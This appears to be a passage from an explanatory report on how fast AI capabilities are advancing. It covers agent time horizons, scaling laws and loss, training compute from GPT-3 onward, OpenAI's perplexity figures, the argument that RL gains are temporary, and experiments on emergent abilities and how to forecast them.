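| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, around the time METR's chart showed the best models completing tasks as long as a working week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap means the chart badly misleads people about what AI can do at work. He has a strong case about the current level of ability. Someone who read "one week" off the chart and gave an AI a week of ordinary research would be disappointed.

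His claim about pace is less convincing. By October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task agents could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's formula to the four percentages gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. These estimates are rough because both lie at or below the bottom of the range OpenAI measured, but they suggest a pace not much slower than METR's.

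Naam bases his claim on the 80% level, where he finds that OpenAI's time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The 80% horizon also barely changed from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5. The length of tasks that models can sometimes complete may be growing faster than the length they can complete reliably. If so, the rate of AI progress depends on the success rate used to measure it.

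## Training compute, prediction loss and efficiency

Developers have usually spent much more on each generation of models than on the last, which might explain the pace of progress. Spending explains GPT-4 very well, but it mostly fails to explain the next two and a half years, when OpenAI's models kept improving, and did so faster, even though the pre-training beneath its main models barely changed by the company's own measure. In 2026 pre-training began to improve quickly again, and people disagree about why.

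### How loss falls with compute

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives some probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. If a model gave the right token a probability of 50%, 80% and 10% in three places, its loss would be

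(0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.07

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. The perplexity here is about 2.9, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to a model's size, data or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The usual form for compute is

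loss = *c* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is training compute and *a*, *b* and *c* come from fitting the curve to real models. The floor, *c*, is the uncertainty in the text itself. Someone who writes "I really like" may go on to "chocolate" or "cycling", and no amount of training can reveal which.

Suppose the floor is 1.70, *b* is 0.15, and a first model's loss is 2.70, which is 1.00 above the floor. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part above the floor by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71.

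| Compute | Part above the floor | Loss | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 | – |
| 10 | 0.71 | 2.41 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.05 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.10 |

The fourth tenfold increase takes a thousand times as much compute as the first and lowers the loss by about a third as much. The formula implied these diminishing returns to scale from the start. It doesn't show how much a 0.10 fall in loss matters.

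These numbers are close to real ones. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated a floor of 1.69 in 2022, and their fit implies a *b* of about 0.15 for a developer who divides compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same experiments in 2024 and got a floor of 1.82. Even with hundreds of training runs, researchers can't estimate the floor very precisely, which matters a good deal for OpenAI's recent figures.

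### Predicting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes the best-known test of a scaling law. The company trained small models with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their loss on code from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted a curve of loss against compute that levels off at a minimum loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI extended the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss, and the prediction was very accurate.

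The extrapolation to GPT-4's loss covered an impressive range of compute. If outside estimates of GPT-4's compute are right, the largest of the small models used for the prediction had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. The prediction's success also means that GPT-4 was not a discontinuity in loss, at least relative to compute. Loss could still have dropped suddenly over time, because a developer that suddenly uses a hundred times as much compute will move far along a smooth curve in one release, and its customers will see a jump.

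OpenAI had less success predicting abilities. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most predictions were good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. In another task, called hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was wise based on the odds and ignore how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

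Average loss hides this sort of thing because many different changes produce the same average. Raising the probability of every correct token by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.01, and so does raising the probability of one correct token in a hundred by a factor of 2.7 while leaving the rest unchanged. If a proof depends on that one token, the second change could matter far more than the first, even though the loss curve would look just as smooth.

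### Compute from GPT-3 to GPT-5

For ordinary language models, training compute is about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training text. Two of the six go on making the prediction and four on working out how to correct the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

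OpenAI never published the figures for GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It fits leaked reports of 13 trillion tokens and a design that uses about 280 billion parameters for each token. The ratio between the two models is then

2.1 × 10²⁵ / 3.1 × 10²³ ≈ 67

If the estimate for GPT-4 is wrong by a factor of two, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 33 to 135.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Compared with the model above |
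|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 67 times |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | perhaps 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 10 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | unknown | less, according to Epoch AI |

The tenfold figure for GPT-4.5 comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. When the model was released, he wrote that each half-step in OpenAI's version numbers had meant roughly ten times the pre-training compute. By that convention, GPT-4 would have used about 100 times as much as GPT-3, which is within the estimate's margin of error.

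Training compute grew about 4.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI has put the trend for leading models in general at four to five times a year, so GPT-4 fit the trend on this measure too. Growth slowed to only about 3.2-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 then used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this was because OpenAI could gain more by giving a smaller model extensive later training than by pre-training another very large one.

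After GPT-4, a new GPT number therefore no longer meant a similar increase in training compute. To repeat the sixty-sevenfold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, GPT-5 would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-4.5 used about a seventh of that, and GPT-5 used even less, so GPT-5 didn't test whether another sixty-sevenfold increase would bring disappointing gains.

GPT-4.5 is better evidence about scale. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, 11 points above GPT-4, but it also benefited from two more years of research. o1 had already scored 142.7 two months earlier. The Decoder describes o1, o3 and o4-mini as models built on GPT-4o, which was much smaller than GPT-4.5 and sold for a small fraction of its price. At that point, training an existing model further was a better use of money than training a bigger one.

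The total supply of AI chips doesn't explain the speed-up either. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. So the ECI and METR's time horizons began to climb faster just as growth in the hardware supply slowed. The supply was still growing very quickly, though, and developers could have moved a larger share of it to whatever worked best.

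### Better methods as extra compute

A better training method lets a developer reach the same loss with less compute, or a lower loss with the same compute. Researchers often express this as effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If each year a company uses 4.5 times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Better data can also improve efficiency. Removing duplicated or worthless text, for example, reduces wasted computation.

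The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared published language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That corresponds to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year. The later *Rosetta Stone* study, which measured efficiency with its combined index of benchmarks, reported estimates that were higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

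Over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, efficiency would have improved about fourfold at the low end of this range and about 56-fold at the high end. With a fourfold gain, the scale-up from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be well short of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even in effective compute. With a 56-fold gain, a modest increase in actual compute would be enough to match it.

It is also uncertain whether efficiency grows at a steady rate. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many individual improvements in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain, while the earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the missing gain came from changes that help more at larger scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is right, part of what looks like steady progress in methods came from bigger training runs,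 so the gains from methods and from compute can't be multiplied together as if they were independent.

Companies can also use efficiency gains to cut prices. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at launch and $15 for GPT-4o fourteen months later. The best scores don't measure most of that progress.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess how pre-training had gone at the leading companies. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist published log-perplexity figures for the company's base models (models after pre-training and before RL) in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should track this number and use it to inform shared safety standards. The figures cover 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model, and are based on held-out code from OpenAI's internal codebase, much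 like the GPT-4 prediction.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what Pachocki associated with different levels. Zvi adds a figure from Microsoft, which ran its own base model on the same code. The last column of the table converts each figure into the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gives to the correct next token.

| Log-perplexity | Model or ability | Perplexity | Typical probability |
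|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 0.82 | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 44% |
| 0.76 | Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 2.1 | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki uses compression to explain how differences that look tiny can separate models so far apart in ability. A model that predicts a file can also compress it, and the file takes less space when each next piece is less surprising. A model at 0.76 could store the same code in about 16% less space than GPT-4, but only by finding regularities in the code that GPT-4 missed.

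The chart omits GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Pachocki conceded that code is a poor guide to the general ability of such old models, so the chart can't show whether the fall from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than later ones. It also omits training compute, which Raschka would have liked to see on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a better score came from a larger run, better methods or different data.

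Loss by design excludes the effects of anything done after pre-training, which is its biggest omission. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, and stressed that it does not depend on RL.

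OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2, although their base models hardly differ. Nearly all of that 27-point gain must have come from later training, longer reasoning and better tools, unless the perplexity figures badly understate the progress in pre-training.

The loss figures may understate the improvement somewhat. Zvi raises the concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model with GPT-4's ability would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. A new model that scored 0.91 would then look no better than GPT-4, despite a real improvement of 0.05. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested that companies may need to report bits per byte, which avoids the problem because a text has the same number of bytes whichever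 tokenizer is used.

Pachocki acknowledged that no one knew in advance which abilities would go with which numbers. He also said that after OpenAI gave its set of open mathematical problems to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Zvi accepts this account but not necessarily the implied cause, because nearly everything else about the models was also improving.

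### Why the loss fell so fast in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's figures, excluding the internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken OpenAI almost seven years at the old rate, compared with a little under one at the new rate.

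The ratio of 7.1 between the two rates attracted attention, but it is sensitive to small changes in the early rate, which is close to zero. If the early rate had been 0.011 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would have been 14, and at 0.033 it would have been under 5. The early trend line also obscures uneven progress. At 0.022 a year, the total drop between 2022 and the end of 2025 would be about 0.08, no more than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. OpenAI's pre-training seems to have improved quickly, stalled and then improved quickly again.

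A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the stall explains the acceleration. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and it kept acquiring chips. When it fixed its problems around March 2026, with a model codenamed Spud, it could apply two years of research at once and then do several larger training runs in quick succession. The public record fits this fairly well. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's president, Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the end of a two-year research effort. At the same launch, Pachocki called recent AI progress "surprisingly slow". Zvi also noted that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexity, so OpenAI took about fourteen months to get back to the level of its largest earlier model.

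If gw is right, the fast fall will end once OpenAI has caught up. It would then be a discontinuity spread over several releases, and weak evidence about the long-run rate. OpenAI's own explanation is fairly similar. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI says in a footnote that the acceleration comes mainly from long-term investment in research and compute and only partly from automation. But it adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027. Automation of that kind would change the trend itself by speeding up further research.

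Nine months of data can't show which of these accounts is right. According to Zvi, the internal model has a clearly lower perplexity than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the catching up wasn't over by November. The next two or three base models should be more informative.

Some of the fall in loss might not reflect general ability. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data. Measuring loss on code is a more specific weakness. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the proportion of code in the training mix, and raising it would probably lower a model's loss on code even if the model got no better at anything else. Microsoft's result of 0.819 with the same tokenizer makes it a little less likely that OpenAI's models did well only because they had learned the habits of OpenAI's programmers. However,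 both companies might be training on more code than before.

Pachocki acknowledged that nobody knows the floor, which is the inherent uncertainty of this code, and that progress will seem to slow as models approach it. The table shows how much effective compute it would take to go from 0.91 to 0.76 for different floors, if *b* were 0.15 in every case.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed |
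|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 21 times |
| 0.6 | 82 times |

The true *b* for this code is also unknown, so the exact multiples are unreliable. But the same fall in loss could represent a modest scale-up or one larger than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The ECI is a rough check on whether the better base models mattered. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 a year later, with hardly any change in pre-training, OpenAI's best score rose by about 11 points. In the next nine months, up to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by 13 to 16 points, depending on the edition of the index used for Astra. OpenAI's models thus improved 1.5 to 2 times as fast after pre-training picked up, on a measure that isn't based on perplexity. This is decent evidence that the fall in perplexity is real, though the speedup is far less than sevenfold.

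### The argument that RL gains are temporary

If pre-training hardly changed from 2023 to 2025, RL is the main candidate to explain the speed-up that began in 2024. That speed-up may not last. RL began as a very small part of the cost of a model, so companies could multiply it many times without spending much more in total, but they can do that only once.

Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1. A tenfold increase in RL raises the total by 9%, from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100. If each tenfold increase produces the same gain in ability, the first gain takes 9 extra units and the third takes 900, which is 4.5 times the previous total.

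RL compute grew quickly at first. OpenAI said that o3, released four months after the full version of o1, had used about ten times as much training compute, apparently meaning RL. At that pace, RL compute would grow a thousandfold in a year. xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, it can't grow faster than a company's total compute for long. At growth of 4.6-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about eighteen months instead of four.

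RL is also an inefficient way to learn. In pre-training, a model gets a correction on every token, but in the simplest kind of RL it may write tens of thousands of tokens and learn only that the final answer was wrong. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Ord estimated in 2025, from OpenAI's published charts, that a gain that required 100 times as much compute when using the model required about 10,000 times as much in RL training.

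Using more compute per answer, known as inference scaling, has a similar limit. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy rising by roughly equal amounts each time the model had several times as long to think. Going from a few hundred tokens of reasoning to tens of thousands was affordable, but increasing it by a similar factor again costs much more, and users pay that cost with every question. Falling prices partly offset this. If GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at 15% of the cost, the same budget buys nearly seven times as much work.

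In a more sceptical version of the argument, RL adds little new ability and mostly makes models do reliably what they could already do occasionally. A base model that solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 50 might solve it in 45 after RL, leaving almost nothing to gain without a better base model. The 27 points OpenAI gained on nearly the same base model seem like a lot to attribute to reliability alone, though no one has shown how much hidden ability GPT-4 had.

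The ECI frontier shows no sign of the slowdown that a simple version of the argument implies, which should probably have been visible by late 2026. The frontier rose at about 13 points a year from o1 to o3, during the tenfold increase. It rose at about the same rate from o3 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although keeping up the earlier growth in RL for those fourteen months would have meant a roughly 3,000-fold increase. Epoch AI describes the frontier since the first reasoning models as advancing linearly. The o1-to-o3 rate is uncertain because the gain was only 4.4 points and each score could be off by a point or two.

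This doesn't refute the argument, because pre-training at OpenAI recovered just when RL gains might have been running out. A steady line on the ECI could consist of two temporary bursts, the first from RL and the second from better base models. A new base model may also allow further gains from RL. The Decoder suggested this when GPT-5.5 came out, comparing its likely role to GPT-4o's as the base for the first reasoning models.

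Companies could settle most of this with data they already have. The most useful data would be the compute they used for pre-training and for RL on each model, and the scores of several versions of the same base model after increasing amounts of RL. If each tenfold increase in RL brought smaller gains, or if RL's share of compute had already levelled off, then the speed-up of 2024 and 2025 was largely temporary. If gains on an unchanged base held up after RL compute had stopped growing faster than other compute, the argument that RL gave a one-time boost would be wrong. To test this, outsiders will have to wait for another period in which a company's perplexity stays flat. OpenAI gained about 11 ECI points in 2025 while its perplexity was flat, and if the boost from RL was a one-off, the company should gain far fewer the next time.

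## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly with scale

A model's loss can fall smoothly while its score on a task stays near zero and then rises sharply. Researchers call an ability that appears this way emergent. Several groups have tested whether these jumps are real by varying the models' size, their training or how their answers are scored. The scoring method seems to explain some of the best-known jumps, but not all. Even a real jump with scale is weaker evidence about the pace of AI progress than it first appears.

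### The jumps reported in 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the smaller models' results. Their main evidence came from five families (GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM), each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. On eight tasks, models from these families did no better than chance up to some size and much better beyond it.

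One arithmetic task was to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several tenfold increases in training compute. Accuracy then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models didn't improve until 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP. When the numbers being added or subtracted had four or five digits, accuracy rose only in the largest GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion parameters.

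Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show that a lack of improvement as models grow can be misleading. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance when given one example, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google later beat chance with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, without making that change in design.

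The size at which an ability appears depends on how a developer trains the model as well as on the task. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM may have had better training data or a better design.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. An arithmetic test usually gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then for an answer of *L* tokens

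chance that the whole answer is right = *p*^*L*

Here is what that means for a ten-step answer.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 99%, the model gets only about two more steps right per answer, but the share of answers it gets entirely right rises from about 10% to about 90%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 50% accuracy per step gets about one whole answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a 200-question test and seem to have no ability at all.

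Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy showed the familiar jump as model size increased. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each one. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on the original all-or-nothing measure.

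This is strong evidence about arithmetic, because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth at every size, because the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and the curve could bend fairly sharply between those two sizes.

The researchers also looked at the jumps that others had claimed on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. To judge whether these rules produce the jumps, we'd need to know how many BIG-Bench results use them. If most do, most jumps would appear under them, whatever their cause.

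Their experiments with images are more convincing on the general point, because the researchers set out to create jumps where none had been reported. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a sequence correctly.

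So scoring alone can produce a jump, but it doesn't necessarily explain every observed jump. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that language models might still have real emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

People often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, even if the other 99 lines are correct. In reply to the mirage argument, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argued in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many practical settings, the measure that matters is itself all-or-nothing. For someone who needs a fully correct answer, the rise from 11% to 90% is a real change in what the model is good for, even though the mirage argument explains why such a jump can happen.

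There is also evidence of thresholds that long answers can't explain. Wei and colleagues had already discussed the scoring problem in their paper, and pointed out that some of their tasks involved classification, where partial credit for intermediate steps isn't the issue.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for such thresholds directly. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then compared the models' pre-training loss with their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to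 rise.

On MMLU and the Chinese exam test, the threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability that a model gave to the correct option. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but not because the models knew more. A model can improve its Brier score just by learning to hedge. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to smooth out LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks, so hedging may account for part of that result.

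However, Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below 2.2. This supports the claim that one can't extrapolate from models that still score at chance, but not the claim that models go from incompetent to expert almost at once. The 2.2 threshold applies only to that training text and tokenizer, so we can't compare it with OpenAI's loss figures for code.

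Some artificial tasks show a hard limit more clearly. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Scoring the task differently would not let a model with too few layers solve it. It is less clear how often such limits matter for frontier models, which have many layers and can also write out intermediate steps.

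Some researchers dispute the word "emergent" for a different reason. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, a 2025 paper, quotes Lu and colleagues' conclusion that supposedly emergent abilities come from a mixture of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. They may be right about the source, but abilities that come from this mixture can still appear abruptly.

### When the same recipe gives different results

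Most charts of emergence show only one model at each size. This is a serious weakness, because two models of the same size can end up with very different abilities after the same training. The difference usually comes from the random seed, a number that sets things like the model's starting parameters.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that did poorly. Larger models were more likely to succeed, and the probability of success rose gradually over most of the range of sizes.

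A gradual change can look sudden when developers train only one model of each size. Suppose a successful model scores 80% and a failed one scores zero, and that the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises from 8% to 24%, 48% and 72%. But a developer who trains one model of each size might see scores of 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%, and report a breakthrough at the third size. Another might see 0%, 80%, 0% and 80%, and find no clear trend.

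The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so the mirage effect alone doesn't explain them. They also found a real minimum size, since models with a single layer never succeeded on the longer sums, however wide they were. But some models succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most seeds did, so a chart with one model per size could put the threshold much too high.

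They couldn't afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took existing models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset some of their final parts to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. Others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies of a model three times as large scored around chance or better. Part of a sudden gain on a multiple-choice test like MMLU may therefore come from learning how to take the test. That might explain some of the MMLU threshold in Du and colleagues' data, but not the one on GSM8K, which isn't multiple-choice.

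*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside models when an ability appears. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, and covered ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models at the two largest sizes learned the task, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds. When a model learned the task, its probability of giving the right answer jumped between one saved copy and the next.

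The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it uses. Some heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the tokens needed for copying. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the leap into the copy of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the new ability, which is good evidence that something inside the model had really changed. Applying this result to programming or scientific research would be a large extrapolation, though, because the models were tiny and the skills very simple.

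Sudden changes like these are compatible with a smooth loss curve. If a large model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly but at different points, its average loss can still fall smoothly, just as a city's population changes fairly smoothly even though each birth is sudden. Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed a theory of this kind, and Schaeffer and colleagues thought it deserved more study. The theory would also help explain how individual benchmark scores can jump while an index of many benchmarks, such as the ECI, rises fairly steadily.

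### Predicting an ability before it appears

If all current models score at chance, their scores can't tell us how close they are to success. Snell and colleagues tried to get around this with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models started to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage of pre-training, than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved this point earlier still. The researchers fitted the pattern with the formula

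*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* come from fitting the data. They then reduced *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate when a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

The researchers based their forecasts only on models with 3 billion parameters, nearly all of which still performed at or close to chance, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The last column of the table converts the forecasts' lead in compute into time, assuming that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

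| Benchmark | How far ahead in compute | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 12 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 11 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5 months |

A year's warning would be useful, but that estimate is probably too high. Better training methods also lower the loss, so a developer could reach the threshold sooner. The test of success was also fairly loose, since a forecast counted if it came within 0.1 of the right loss. Snell and colleagues' forecast for a harder programming benchmark shows how much that margin can matter. They estimated that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 below that of a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, and that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it. They had no such model to check the forecast against.

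In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made much longer-range forecasts by giving models part of the solution. In one version, they showed a model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. Without a hint, models in the Delphi family scored near zero on GSM8K up to about 10²² FLOP. With half of the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. The researchers could then measure how scores changed with compute and hint size, and use this to predict scores without a hint.

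Their best forecast used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times as much compute. It came within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, a simpler version of hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 points.

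This is the best evidence so far that a jump can be real, at least on the usual score, and still be predictable. But researchers can't yet use this method to predict whatever a new frontier model might do. The larger models already existed, and the researchers needed correct solutions to make the hints. For the thousandfold forecast, they also used a second model, which could see the solution, to influence each word of the answer. Most importantly, someone has to choose the ability in advance, so the method can't detect one that nobody has thought to test.

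### Scale, calendar time and surprise

People use "sudden" to mean that an ability jumps as models get larger, that it jumps from one date to another, or that nobody could have predicted it, and each of these claims can be true without the others.

The models on either side of a jump with scale may appear at the same time or many months apart. OpenAI described GPT-3 models of several sizes together in 2020, so the leap in three-digit arithmetic between them did not happen over time. But suppose a score rises from 5% to 80% over a tenfold increase in compute, which would look dramatic on a chart of model sizes. At the pace of growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4, that increase takes about eighteen months, and with frequent releases along the way, the score would climb steadily.

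Abilities can also improve suddenly without any change in scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. A chart of accuracy against model size that used the old prompt throughout would not show this improvement.

Predictability depends on what forecasters know. In the ten-step example, the steep rise in complete answers would surprise someone who saw only the final scores, but not someone who could measure accuracy per step. Finding a smooth measure afterwards is much easier than making a forecast, though. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks had been improving before the scores moved, but they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise. Gradual change isn't always predictable either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments,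 the probability of success changed gradually, but the result of any one training run still depended partly on chance.

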